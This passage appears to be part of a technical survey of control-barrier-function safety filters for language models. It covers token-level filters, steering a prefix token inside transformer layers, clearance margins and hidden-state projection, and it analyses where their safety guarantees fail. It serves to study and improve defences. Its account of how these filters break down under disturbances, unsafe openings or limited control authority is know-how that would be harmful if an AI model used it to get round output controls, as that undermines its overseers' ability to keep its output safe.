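The reduction in interventions reported in 2024 is inconsistent here. The filter rejected fewer tokens than the blocklist at λ = 0.2 and 0.6, but more at 0.4 and 0.8. Positiveness hardly changes between λ = 0 and λ = 0.8, and three of the four intermediate settings score slightly below the blocklist. Miyaoka and Inoue interpret the table as showing a trade-off that λ controls and recommend a value strictly between 0 and 1. The results support avoiding λ = 1 but give little reason to prefer an intermediate value to a blocklist.

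The differences in naturalness are also small. In the Japanese study, individual naturalness scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the spread was similar here, an average over 50 texts would have a standard error of about 0.03, so the gap between 0.364 at λ = 0.4 and 0.358 for the blocklist could easily be due to chance.

The number of rejected tokens is also a poor measure of how strongly the filter intervenes. In the four-token example, A and D each count as one rejection, but removing A removes ten times as much probability as removing D. The average of −ln P(A) over all steps would have measured the quantity the theorem is about.

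At λ = 1, positiveness rose to 0.660, but the filter rejected about 350 candidates for every token generated, and generation took almost five times as long as without a filter. One continuation of "I agree with you on" ended in a run of hashtags that included "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". Because the score cannot fall at this setting, the filter favours text that keeps raising it, which for this classifier apparently meant strings of cheerful words.

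For the Japanese study, the two researchers took openings from 100 random Reddit posts and set λ to 0.4. Without the filter, 65% of the texts ended outside the safe set, and with it none did. They computed both figures with the classifier that the filter uses, so the filter's rule guarantees the second result for any text that starts inside the safe set. GPT-4's average rating for naturalness fell from 0.62 to 0.59, and each step took 21% longer. Rejection sampling would also have left no texts outside the safe set by this measure. It would take about three attempts per text if every opening had the same 35% chance of ending inside the set. The token filter takes much less time than that, and it also controls the score of every unfinished text.

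Miyaoka and Inoue compared the look-ahead version of the filter with blockwise best-of-K, a method that generates K blocks and takes the highest-scoring one even if it falls outside the safe set. Both used blocks of three tokens, and the filter used λ = 0.2. With K = 2, 30% of the best-of-K texts were not positive, compared with none of the filtered ones. With K = 4, it was 2% compared with none, and with K = 5 both methods had none. The filtered texts also scored higher for naturalness, with 0.722 compared with 0.592 at K = 2 and 0.727 compared with 0.701 at K = 5. So the filter helps most when the system can generate only a few candidates.

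Two other figures from this comparison are hard to interpret. The filter took about half as long per token as best-of-K, even though it has to generate at least as many blocks, so the difference probably comes from the implementation. The naturalness scores are also all far above the 0.375 that unfiltered text received in the single-token test. Counting probability twice could explain part of this gap for the filter, but not for best-of-K, so the scores from the two tests should not be compared.

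In later work from the same group, *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*, Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka report that CBF-LLM kept Llama 3 on a chosen topic, even under conditions meant to distract it. This again tests whether the filter can keep a score within an allowed range, without using harmful requests.

### The premises of the guarantee

The selector can't draw a token whose probability is zero, so the guarantee holds for every random draw, not just on average. It still depends on a safe opening, at least one token at every step that passes the filter, and a model that classifies unfinished text correctly.

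The 2025 experiment used posts chosen to ensure a safe opening. A deployed system has to accept whatever the user writes. If that text is outside the safe set, later text can pass the filter and still be outside the set.

The premise about the classifier is doubtful even for sentiment. RoBERTa was trained on complete texts, and Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge that it may misclassify a fragment such as "It is a". Mistakes also appear in longer passages. They count as positive one continuation that passed the blocklist filter in 2024, although it contains the sentence "The world is too great and your work is too tiny."

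Whether some token always passes is an open question. When b is positive and λ is below 1, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens will usually contain one that barely changes the score, such as a comma. But Miyaoka and Inoue do not prove this, and nothing in the training of an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier ensures it. So b is a barrier function, but no one has shown that it is a control barrier function. Miyaoka and Inoue mention relaxing the condition so that it holds only with a chosen probability, which would allow more freedom but give up certainty. Otherwise, a system that runs out of passing tokens has to delete some of its text and try a different continuation, or stop.

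## Guarantees over layers: steering one token inside the transformer

Silvestre and colleagues treat each layer as a time step and try to prove that the filter always has a permitted intervention, a premise still unproved for token filters. They put one extra token in front of the prompt and let a controller change its vector freely during the forward pass. They claim that for almost every choice of attention weights, some change to this vector satisfies a barrier condition.

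### Depth as time

A transformer layer adds a correction to each token's vector. With a step size h, the update is new = old + h·correction, which has the same form as a step of Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for approximating the solution of a differential equation. *Local Projected Controllability of Nonlocal Continuity Equations* (2026) lets h shrink and the number of layers L grow while T = L·h stays fixed. In this limit, a forward pass runs from time t = 0 to t = T.

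Normalisation keeps the vectors from growing. Silvestre and colleagues model it as a rescaling that puts every token's vector y on the ellipsoid yᵀWy = 1, where W is a fixed matrix. Related work mostly uses a sphere, which *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (2026) describes as an idealisation of layer normalisation.

Two pushes move each token along this surface. Let yⱼ be the vector of token j and z the vector of the last token. For one attention head (real layers add up several), the push on z is

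Σⱼ wⱼ U yⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(zᵀP yⱼ).

The matrix P determines how much weight each token receives, and U transforms what it contributes. The feedforward part adds a push that depends on z alone. In a real layer it works on the output of attention, but the difference is of order h² and disappears in the limit, so the two pushes add up to the drift, the motion that occurs without intervention. Earlier models often had no feedforward part. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) keeps only attention and normalisation, and *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (2025) leaves out the feedforward layers to isolate attention. Silvestre and colleagues count the inclusion of feedforward layers among their paper's contributions.

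How well the equation describes a trained model depends on how smoothly the weights change from layer to layer. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) puts the usual depth at 10 to 100 layers and assumes weights that vary continuously with t. For residual networks, the wider family of networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input, *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) bounds the gap between network and equation, but the bound does not shrink to zero with depth unless the layers vary smoothly. In image-recognition experiments, *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) found that training produced smooth weights when all layers started out identical and the activation function was smooth. Some other set-ups produced weights that jumped between layers, and those networks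 were more accurate.

### The controlled token

Silvestre and colleagues remove the first token's own attention and feedforward updates and replace them with an input u:

dy₁/dt = Π(u),

where Π removes the part of u that would take y₁ off the ellipsoid. All other tokens keep their usual drift. The method resembles prefixing, in which a developer puts fixed extra tokens before the prompt to steer the model away from harmful answers, except that here the single prefix token moves during the pass. The input has no size limit. Silvestre and colleagues suggest choosing it as close as possible to the motion the first token would have had anyway, so that the model's behaviour changes little.

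The first position is a natural choice because in most language models every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. In *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) survey results on how strong this influence becomes in very deep models. With causal attention, no feedforward layers and U equal to the identity matrix, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at the position of the first. They also ran a sentence repeatedly through the layers of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and after four runs every position decoded to the word "The". But the influence becomes this strong only at depths where no usable text is left, and a safety filter has to work within a single run.

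### Why the barrier needs a second derivative

The harm score depends on z, the last token's vector, but the input u moves y₁. A change in y₁ immediately changes the attention push on z, and so the velocity of z, but not z itself. The rate db/dt therefore contains no u, so at a given state the ordinary barrier condition db/dt ≥ −α(b) either holds or fails whatever the controller does.

Cars pose the same problem, since the brake changes a car's speed at once and its distance from the car in front only later. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, use cruise control as their example and solve the problem with an auxiliary function. For the transformer it is

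b₁ = db/dt + α(b),

where db/dt is the rate of change that the drift alone produces. Differentiating b₁ brings in the acceleration of the score, which does contain u. The filter then enforces

db₁/dt ≥ −α₁(b₁),

where α₁ is a second function of the same kind as α.

The proof applies the ordinary barrier argument twice. If b₁ starts at or above zero, the enforced condition keeps it there. Since b₁ ≥ 0 means db/dt ≥ −α(b), the ordinary condition for b also holds. So if b starts at or above zero, it stays there too.

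Both starting conditions must hold for the guarantee to apply. Suppose b = 0.2, the score is rising by 0.5 per unit of time, and α(b) = b. Then b₁ = −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the guarantee does not apply even though the score is below the threshold. With α(b) = 3b, b₁ is 0.1 and the same start meets both conditions. Xiao and Belta note that a suitable α always exists when b is positive at the start, but not when b is zero and already falling. However, a steeper α lets the score approach the threshold faster and leaves more of the correction for later.

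The filter therefore keeps only part of the safe set invariant, namely the states where both b and b₁ are at least zero. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) makes this point for mechanical systems, where the smaller set amounts to a safe distance that depends on speed.

Jumps between layers are a bigger problem here than for an ordinary barrier, because b₁ includes a velocity and so depends on the current layer's weights. Suppose b = 0.2 and α(b) = b, as before. If the score rises at a rate of 0.1 in one layer, b₁ is 0.1. If the next layer's weights make the score rise at 0.5, b₁ drops to −0.3 at the layer boundary, before the state or the input changes. The continuous theory excludes such jumps by assuming that b₁ is differentiable. Singh and colleagues, who build on the same model, accordingly assume that the drift is differentiable in t.

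### The theorem

The enforced condition has the form r + c·u ≥ −α₁(b₁), where u is the input and r is the part that does not depend on it. If c is nonzero and the size of u is unlimited, some input always satisfies the condition. If c is zero, u does not affect whether the condition holds. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example of a system whose coefficient is zero at a point, and for which no barrier function that keeps the output within the desired margin can meet the definition of a higher-order control barrier function.

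For the transformer, c is minus the gradient of the score multiplied by J, the derivative of the attention push on z with respect to y₁. The theorem's premises control these two factors. Let D be an open set of states that contains every state with b ≥ 0 and, at the start of the pass, b₁ ≥ 0. Silvestre and colleagues assume that the score s is twice differentiable, so that the acceleration exists, and that the gradient of s with respect to z is nonzero everywhere in D outside the interior of the smaller set. They also assume that J is surjective at every state in D and at every depth, which means the controller can change the velocity of z in any direction along the ellipsoid by moving the first token suitably.

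By the theorem, b is a second-order control barrier function under these premises, meaning that at every state in D, some u satisfies the enforced condition. By the two-step argument, if b ≥ 0 and b₁ ≥ 0 at the start of the pass and the controller always applies an input that satisfies the condition, the harm score stays at or below τ throughout the pass. Xiao and Belta also require the controller to be Lipschitz, so the input it applies can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state.

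Surjectivity is a stronger condition than necessary. The filter needs only one direction of movement that lowers the score's rate of increase, so c could be nonzero even if J is not surjective.

### Almost every choice of weights

A corollary replaces the assumption about J with a claim about typical models. For one attention head, the derivative of the push before projection onto the ellipsoid is, up to a constant factor,

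w₁ U [I + (y₁ − ȳ) zᵀP],

where I is the identity matrix and ȳ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by attention. The identity term is there because moving the first token changes what it contributes. The other term reflects the change in the attention weights themselves.

The determinant of this matrix is a real analytic function of the entries of P and U, meaning that it equals its power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Silvestre and colleagues rule out the first case by setting P = 0 and U = I. All tokens then receive equal weight, and the matrix is a nonzero multiple of the identity, so its determinant is not zero. Therefore, at any given state and depth, weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution give an invertible matrix with probability 1.

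This does not verify the condition for a given model. Singh and colleagues point out that the exceptional weights can differ from state to state. Suppose, for example, that a model has a single weight P and a state y, both between 0 and 1, and that the condition fails only when P = y. At each state, only one value of P is bad, which is a set of length zero, but every model fails at the state where y equals its own P. Trained weights are also not random draws. Singh and colleagues therefore require a check at the deployed weights over the whole region where the guarantee must hold.

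The check they propose is that the determinant is not zero, and this is not enough. The determinant concerns movements in every direction of the surrounding space, whereas tokens can move only along the ellipsoid. Take two tokens on a circle, with P = 0 and U = I, so that each receives half the attention. If the first token is at angle φ and the last at angle θ, the push on the last token along the circle is 0.5·sin(φ − θ). Its derivative with respect to φ is 0.5·cos(φ − θ), which is zero when the tokens are 90 degrees apart. The determinant is 0.25 at every angle. (The claim that J is surjective for almost all weights at a fixed state survives, because one can choose a rotation that carries y₁ to z as the example instead of U = I.)

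### What the first token cannot do

The surjectivity premise cannot hold throughout the region where the theorem needs it, whatever the weights. Fix all the tokens except the first and let y₁ range over the whole ellipsoid. Because the ellipsoid is a closed surface without an edge, there is a position where the first token slows the rise of the score as much as it can, and a small movement from there in any direction has no first-order effect on that rate. The coefficient c is therefore zero there, so J is not surjective if the gradient of the score is nonzero. Since b₁ is also highest at this position, b₁ ≥ 0 here if it is for any position of the first token. The failure then lies inside the set that the filter is supposed to keep invariant.

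The filter can fail at such states, even though c·u is only one part of the condition. The two tokens on the circle give an example. Let the score be 1 − cos θ with a threshold of 1, so that b = cos θ and the safe set runs from −90 to 90 degrees. Suppose the feedforward part pushes the last token towards 180 degrees at a speed of 1.6·sin θ. At θ = 60° this is about 1.39 radians per unit of time, and the first token can counter at most 0.5 of it. With the first token at its best position, φ = −30°, and α(b) = 2b, b is 0.5, db/dt is about −0.77 and b₁ is about 0.23, so both starting conditions hold. But the last token moves outward at 0.88 or more wherever the first token goes, and it crosses the threshold in less than 0.6 units of time.

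A slightly different P or U would not change this outcome, so the guarantee fails on a set of weights with positive volume, and the corollary cannot be correct as stated. Changing α does not help, because every α admits some starting states just past about 18 degrees, where the outward push is stronger than any the first token can supply. An unlimited u can move the first token arbitrarily fast, but the token stays on the ellipsoid, and the push it can exert from any point there is limited.

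Longer prompts are likely to make this worse. With equal attention over 1,000 tokens, the first token contributes a thousandth of the attention push on z, and the controller cannot directly influence the feedforward push. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) contains a theorem on which outputs of a self-attention layer an attacker or designer can reach by choosing some of the input tokens. The threshold in the theorem's condition scales linearly with the number of chosen tokens, which suggests steering several prefix tokens instead of one. Silvestre and colleagues chose a single token to keep the intervention small.

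Xiao and Belta's two-step argument still holds. If an admissible input exists at every moment of the pass, the score stays at or below τ. But the existence of such an input remains unproved for the layer clock, as it does for the token clock.

### Where the score is flat

The gradient of the score can also vanish, and then c is zero however well the first token steers z. Such critical points always exist, because a smooth score on a closed surface has a maximum and a minimum. Silvestre and colleagues allow them in the interior of the smaller set and handle them through the choice of α₁. At a critical point the drift has no first-order effect on the score, so b₁ equals α(b), which they take to be positive in the interior. For example, if b₁ is at least 0.1 at every critical point and the drift never lowers it there faster than 5 per unit of time, α₁(b₁) = 50·b₁ is sufficient. The condition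 then allows b₁ to fall at a rate of 5 or more at all these points, so it holds without the input.

Singh and colleagues are more cautious, excluding a neighbourhood of every critical point from D and claiming safety only while the trajectory stays in D. They do this because the correction needed can grow without limit as the gradient goes to zero. If the condition falls short by 0.2, the smallest sufficient change to the input has length 0.4 when c has length 0.5, and length 20 when c has length 0.01. A real system has some bound on its inputs, so the condition may be impossible to satisfy near a critical point.

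Under the narrower claim, the certified region has a hole around the states that the classifier scores as least harmful, because the score's minimum is also a critical point. A trajectory that drifts into the hole loses its certificate. The steep α₁ of the earlier paper avoids this, and a slope somewhat above the minimum, say 60 instead of 50, would also leave some slack near the critical points, so the filter would not need huge corrections there. But a steep α₁ also lets b₁ fall quickly elsewhere, and the filter then has to intervene late, with large corrections. Singh and colleagues handle the other source of trouble better, because their D need not contain the whole safe set and can leave out the states where J fails, which the earlier theorem has to include.

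### From one pass to the next token

When the next pass begins, the last position holds the embedding of the new token, and the classifier scores it in a different context. The theorem does not relate the values of b and b₁ at the start of this pass to their values at the end of the previous one. Proving safety for a whole answer by induction over the tokens would require showing that a safe pass followed by token selection always leads to an admissible start. Silvestre and colleagues do not show this, so both starting conditions have to be checked again at every token.

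The repeated passes also affect how much computation the method needs. Silvestre and colleagues expect the extra computation to be modest because the constraint on u is linear. But in an ordinary model with causal attention, adding a token leaves the vectors of earlier tokens unchanged, and the system stores what it needs from them for the next pass. If the steered token takes a different path in each pass, the vectors of the tokens that attend to it also change, and the system has to recompute them all.

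Silvestre and colleagues define the score of z as the toxicity of the text that results from appending the next token predicted from z. If the predicted token is the most probable one, the score is a step function. It stays constant while the same token is most probable and jumps when another token replaces it. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the score does not satisfy the theorem's premises.

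The average harm score over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, would be smooth, but it can be low even when some of those tokens are harmful. Suppose tokens that lead to a score of 0.1 have a total probability of 90%, and tokens that lead to 0.9 have the other 10%. The average is 0.18, so with τ = 0.5 the state is well inside the safe set, yet one draw in ten produces a text that scores 0.9. Miyaoka and Inoue's filter avoids this problem because it scores the text with each candidate token appended.

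It is also unclear what a score means halfway through the layers, because the model produces its output only from the final state. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) also reads its particle model's output after a specified time T. To score z at layer 10 of 40, the classifier has to treat it as if the pass ended there, although training adapted the output step to vectors from layer 40. Only the score at T matters to someone reading the output. Suppose the score starts at 0.3, rises to 0.95 in the middle layers and ends at 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the output is acceptable, but the filter would still intervene because the proof requires the score to stay below the threshold at every depth. This requirement is even stranger at t = 0, when z is only the embedding of the last token in the text and attention has not yet added anything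 from the other words. A high score there puts the whole pass outside the guarantee.

Silvestre and colleagues leave controller design outside the scope of their paper and report no experiment. Singh and colleagues later gave a formula for the input and simulated it with two tokens on a circle. They leave testing on a pretrained model such as GPT-2 to future work.

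## Keeping a clearance from the threshold

The first-token filter of Silvestre and colleagues keeps the barrier value b at or above zero but sets no minimum distance from zero. With α(b) = b, b can fall from 0.4 at the start of a pass to about 0.15 after one unit of time, 0.05 after two and 0.02 after three. The trajectory can then stay near the edge of the safe set for the rest of the pass without violating the theorem.

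When the state is at the edge of the safe set, a small error is enough to push it out. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) prove that the safe set stays invariant under a disturbance that vanishes at the boundary. Under a small persistent disturbance, they prove stability only for a larger set. As with the model errors discussed earlier, this set extends past the boundary by an amount that grows with the disturbance.

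Singh and colleagues therefore require a clearance ε, so that b stays above ε instead of just above zero.

### A penalty that grows near the clearance

Their filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty V(b) that falls as b rises and grows without bound as b falls to ε. The main example is

V(b) = ln(b/(b − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.22 at b = 0.5, 0.69 at b = 0.2 and 4.6 at b = 0.101.

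The filter cannot drive the penalty all the way to zero. Harm scores are never negative, so b can't exceed τ and V can't fall below V(τ). Singh and colleagues therefore choose a target level b* between ε and τ and require

dV/dt ≤ −β(V(b) − V(b*)),

where β is a positive constant. Below the target, the excess penalty has to shrink exponentially. Above it, b may fall, but only at a limited speed.

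Integrating the condition gives

V(b(t)) ≤ V(b*) + (V(b(0)) − V(b*))·e^(−βt).

The penalty therefore never exceeds the larger of V(b(0)) and V(b*). Since V falls as b rises, this means

b(t) ≥ min(b(0), b*).

Both values on the right are above ε, so the trajectory never reaches the clearance. With ε = 0.1, b* = 0.3 and β = 2, if a pass starts at b = 0.2, b never drops below 0.2 and is at least 0.28 after one unit of time.

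The filter enforces this by requiring db/dt ≥ w(b), where w(b) = β(V(b) − V(b*))/|V′(b)|. Because the input acts on the last token only indirectly, the filter has to work with the slack σ = db/dt − w(b), keeping dσ/dt ≥ −μ(σ), where μ is an increasing function with μ(0) = 0. If σ starts at or above zero, it then stays there, by the same argument as for b₁ in the earlier filter.

This also requires db/dt to be at least w(b) when the pass begins. At b = 0.2 the score must be falling by at least 0.12 per unit of time, while at b = 0.4 it may be rising by up to 0.28. The system can check this condition from the prompt before generation, but Singh and colleagues do not address what to do with a prompt that fails. Their theorem also covers a trajectory only while it remains where the first token can influence the score.

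The floor does not depend on the penalty being infinite at ε. Any smooth required rate that is positive below the target and zero at the target gives the same floor. The plain filter has such a rate if the designer lowers its threshold from τ to τ − b*. With α equal to twice the new barrier value, it requires db/dt ≥ 2(b* − b). For b* = 0.3, the two rules compare as follows:

| b | Rate required by the penalty | Rate required by the plain filter with a lower threshold |
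|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −0.28 | −0.20 |

The penalty is very large near the clearance, but the rate it requires there is close to zero because a steep penalty drops a lot for a tiny rise in b. The penalty therefore accepts more starting states close to the clearance than the plain filter with a lower threshold does, but it pushes the trajectory away from the clearance more weakly.

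### Two tokens on a circle

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a transformer with one attention head and two tokens that move on a circle. The score is s = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the last token and a fixed safe direction. With a threshold of τ = 0.5, the barrier function is b = cos θ − 0.5, and the safe set extends 60 degrees to either side of the safe direction. b equals the clearance of 0.1 at about 53 degrees (cos θ = 0.6) and the target of 0.3 at about 37 degrees (cos θ = 0.8). The first token stays still unless the filter moves it.

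They ran 150 trials without disturbances, all from starting states that met the start condition:

| | Plain filter | Filter with clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach (lowest b) | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Mean closest approach | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Trials that left the safe set | 0% | 0% |
| Trials that breached the clearance | not applicable | 1.3% |
| Control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

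The median trial came within about 5 degrees of the threshold with the plain filter and within about 27 degrees with the new one. Much of this difference is probably due to the settings, since the plain filter only had to keep the last token within 60 degrees, while the new one aimed for 37. Singh and colleagues do not report results for a plain filter with its threshold lowered to 0.2, which would have separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of aiming for a smaller angle.

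The new filter also needed about 56 times the control effort. On a circle, an effort of 24.2 corresponds to the first token turning at almost four revolutions per unit of time. Such large inputs are hard to reconcile with the original aim of changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. Singh and colleagues describe the extra effort as a result of keeping a larger buffer. Their theorem assumes no limit on the size of the input, and they claim no guarantee for systems with such a limit.

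### How much disturbance the clearance absorbs

A second result limits how far a disturbance can lower the barrier value. Suppose an unwanted input of size at most δ is added to the filter's own, and let G be the largest factor by which the input can affect the filter's condition. With μ(σ) = σ, as in the simulation, the disturbance can lower the slack to −Gδ at worst, so db/dt is at least w(b) − Gδ. If the barrier value starts at or above the highest level at which w(b) = Gδ, it can't fall below that level.

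With the simulation's settings, Gδ = 0.05 lowers the floor from 0.30 to about 0.27, and Gδ = 0.10 lowers it to about 0.23. The required rate peaks at about 0.117, so the theorem gives no floor when Gδ is larger than that. By the same calculation, the plain filter with a lower threshold gives a higher floor of 0.3 − Gδ/2, which stays above the clearance until Gδ reaches 0.4.

If the designer knows G and δ, the filter can add Gδ to the required rate for the slack, which restores the original floor. But G is a worst case over the whole certified region, so this correction may be much larger than necessary for most states.

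The budget covers only disturbances that enter through the first token. If the equations describe the attention or feedforward layers incorrectly, the error changes db/dt directly, and the first token cannot immediately cancel it. Singh and colleagues cite model mismatch as one reason for a clearance, but they give only a sketch for this case and do not claim a theorem.

They also ran simulations with adversarial disturbances, using 40 trials for each size and the filter without the correction:

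| Disturbance δ | Plain filter: left the safe set | Filter with clearance: left the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| 0.20 | 78% | 65% |

At 0.10, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although 42% of the new filter's trials breached the clearance. At 0.20, the difference is about five trials out of 40, which could easily be due to chance. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation does not yet confirm the budget.

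### A continuous proof and a sampled filter

Without any disturbance, two trials out of 150 breached the threshold. The theorem rules out such breaches, but it assumes that the controller updates its input at every instant. The simulation instead computes an input and holds it for a short time step. The state changes during the step, so the input may no longer satisfy the condition.

Suppose a plain filter measures b = 0.05 and allows db/dt = −0.05. If db/dt then falls by 1 per unit of time while the input is held, b is about −0.10 after a step of 0.5. After a step of 0.05, b is still about 0.046, and the filter can correct its input. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) state more generally in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that meeting the barrier condition only at the sampling instants does not ensure safety.

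They also show how to repair the guarantee. Let Δ be the length of a step and M a bound on how fast db/dt can fall during it. If the filter requires

db/dt ≥ −(1 − λ)·b/Δ + MΔ/2

at each sampling instant, then b is at least λ times its old value at the end of the step, and it stays at or above zero in between. The second term is the price of sampling. It makes the permitted rate of decrease reach zero while b is still MΔ²/(2(1 − λ)), so the filter may keep the trajectory out of a band next to the boundary. With M = 1 and λ = 0.5, that band is 0.01 wide for a step of 0.1 and 0.25 wide for a step of 0.5. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) has a related condition that uses no derivatives of b, with an added margin proportional to the length of the step.

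Breeden and colleagues assume that the input affects db/dt directly, but the first token's input does not. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) extends the approach to inputs that act through higher derivatives. Both methods need bounded inputs, because M could otherwise be infinite. To use either one, Singh and colleagues would have to limit the filter's input, or keep the trajectory away from states where the first token has little influence and the correction becomes very large. They estimate that the error between samples is proportional to the time step, but leave the constants and the choice of step to future work.

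They consider sampling a plausible cause of the two breaches because the filter's condition changes very steeply near ε, but they have not yet checked whether smaller steps prevent the breaches. Another possible cause is the first token's limited influence. The determinant test they used to certify the attention weights does not exclude positions on the circle where a small movement of the first token has no effect on the last token's velocity. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows how a sampled filter can fail because of such positions. Where the input has almost no effect on the condition, the condition permits almost any input, and the system then applies that input for a whole step. In the paper's simulation of a model fitted to a small drone, the state left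 the safe set even though the filter ran every millisecond.

A real transformer has no states between layers, so a violation there would not matter, but the number of layers limits how small a step can be. The designer needs b to stay above the clearance at the next layer, which a condition on rates does not ensure. A discrete condition could test this directly, but it would have to use the value of b two layers ahead, because moving the first token at one layer does not change the last token until two layers later.

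### A smooth substitute for the classifier

The clearance must also cover any difference between the true classifier's score and the score from the smooth substitute that the filter needs. If the two scores differ by at most η everywhere, enforcing a clearance of ε on the substitute gives the true score a clearance of at least ε − η. If η is larger than ε, the true score may cross the threshold even while the filter's condition holds.

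Testing the two classifiers on a finite sample cannot establish η by itself, because they can agree on every tested vector and still differ on untested ones. With a limit on how fast their difference can change, each test would also cover a small neighbourhood around the tested vector. But a grid with only ten points along each axis of Qwen2-1.5B's hidden-state space has 10^1,536 points, which is too many to test.

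A small average error cannot replace this bound. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of a function with one input. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19. If a substitute classifier had the same errors, a clearance of 0.1 would be far larger than the average error, but the true score could still exceed the threshold by 0.09.

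They also prove a lower bound on the number of samples that any learning method needs to recover every ReLU network of a given size to within a fixed error at every input. (ReLU networks set negative values to zero inside their layers, as many classifiers do.) When the permitted error is very small, the bound grows exponentially with the number of input variables. For 15 input variables, seven layers, weights of at most 2 and an error of 1/1024, it exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The bound applies to the worst case over all networks of that size. Knowing more about the function, for example that it is close to a polynomial, can make the task feasible.

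One substitute that Singh and colleagues suggest is a distilled network, a "student" trained to imitate the original classifier, its "teacher". *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found in image classification experiments that students could make very different predictions from their teachers, even when the students had the capacity to match them exactly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how often student and teacher chose the same class, and the rate was always below 100%.

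A designer who knows the classifier's weights can avoid sampling. Replacing each ReLU with the smooth function ln(1 + e^(kx))/k changes its output by at most (ln 2)/k, or 0.007 for k = 100. The weights limit how much the later layers can amplify this change, which gives a proven value of η, though it may be loose for a deep network. This does not work for a classifier available only as a service, because the designer can't see its weights.

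## Correcting hidden states with learned boundaries

Steering through the first token requires equations for the whole network, and changing that token is sometimes not enough to prevent harm. Other methods overwrite hidden states in a pretrained model without changing its weights. When a hidden state lies outside a learned region, they replace it with one inside the region or closer to it, and the remaining layers use the new state.

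Direct editing guarantees that a permitted intervention exists as long as the learned region contains at least one state, because the system can set the hidden state to any vector. Neither the token filters nor the first-token filters guaranteed this. The effect of the edited state on the text and on later states remains to be shown.

### The nearest allowed state

The simplest correction moves a state to the nearest point of a half-space. Suppose the harm score is s = w·z with w = (3, 4), and the threshold is τ = 5. The state z = (2, 1) scores 3·2 + 4·1 = 10, so its barrier value is b = τ − s = −5.

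The score rises fastest in the direction of w, so the shortest way to lower it is to move straight against w. Subtracting k·w from z lowers the score by k·|w|² = 25k. The score has to fall by 5, so k = 0.2 and the new state is

(2, 1) − 0.2·(3, 4) = (1.4, 0.2).

The corrected state scores 4.2 + 0.8 = 5, which is exactly the threshold. The correction has length 1, and no shorter one would reach the threshold, because a move of length r changes the score by at most |w|·r = 5r.

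In general, a state with w·z > τ moves to

z′ = z − ((w·z − τ)/|w|²)·w,

and every other state stays where it is. The corrected state has b = 0 and therefore no clearance. A designer who wants some can project onto a lower threshold. With a limit of 4 instead of 5, the same state would move to (1.28, 0.04).

### Linear control

Cheng and colleagues apply this projection at every layer, using the half-spaces w·z ≥ ln(1/p − 1) from their linear probes, where p is the highest permitted probability of toxicity. If a state lies outside, the system adds

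((ln(1/p − 1) − w·z)/|w|²)·w

to the state. For example, let p = 0.1, w·z = −1 and |w| = 2. The probe gives a toxicity probability of 0.73. The required value of w·z is 2.20, so the system moves the state by 3.20/2 = 1.60 in the direction of w, and the probability becomes exactly 0.1.

Cheng and colleagues originally wanted to minimize the total of squared corrections over all layers, taking into account that a correction at one layer changes the input to the next. Solving this would require working backwards through the network for every token, and the layers are too irregular for that to guarantee the best answer. They therefore solve each layer separately.

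Correcting each layer separately can make the corrections larger than necessary. Suppose a one-dimensional state is 1 at the first layer, which is allowed. The second layer triples it to 3, but the state must be at least 6 there. Separate correction adds nothing at the first layer and 3 at the second, so the sum of squared corrections is 3² = 9. Adding 0.9 at the first layer gives 5.7 at the second, which then needs only another 0.3, and the sum falls to 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

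The theorem proves that the formula gives the smallest correction for one layer. The safety claim follows directly from the procedure, since the system checks each state and, if it arrives outside the region, moves it back inside with one correction. The method therefore doesn't need a barrier condition to preserve safety from one layer to the next.

Cheng and colleagues describe the result as guaranteed "in probability", meaning that the probe's estimate of toxicity never exceeds p. This does not guarantee that at most a share p of the texts will be toxic. That would follow only if the probe's estimates matched the actual frequencies, including for states that the correction has placed on the boundary.

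They tested the method on Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B with 300 openings of web texts, half of which had a toxic continuation in the original collection. Each model wrote up to 50 tokens. A separate classifier trained on Twitter data measured toxicity, and the researchers rated the writing's quality without knowing which method had produced it. They report that the method steered the models away from toxic text while maintaining quality. Because this classifier was not one of the probes, the theorem did not guarantee the outcome, unlike the sentiment results that Miyaoka and Inoue computed with their filter's own classifier.

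### Safety Polytope

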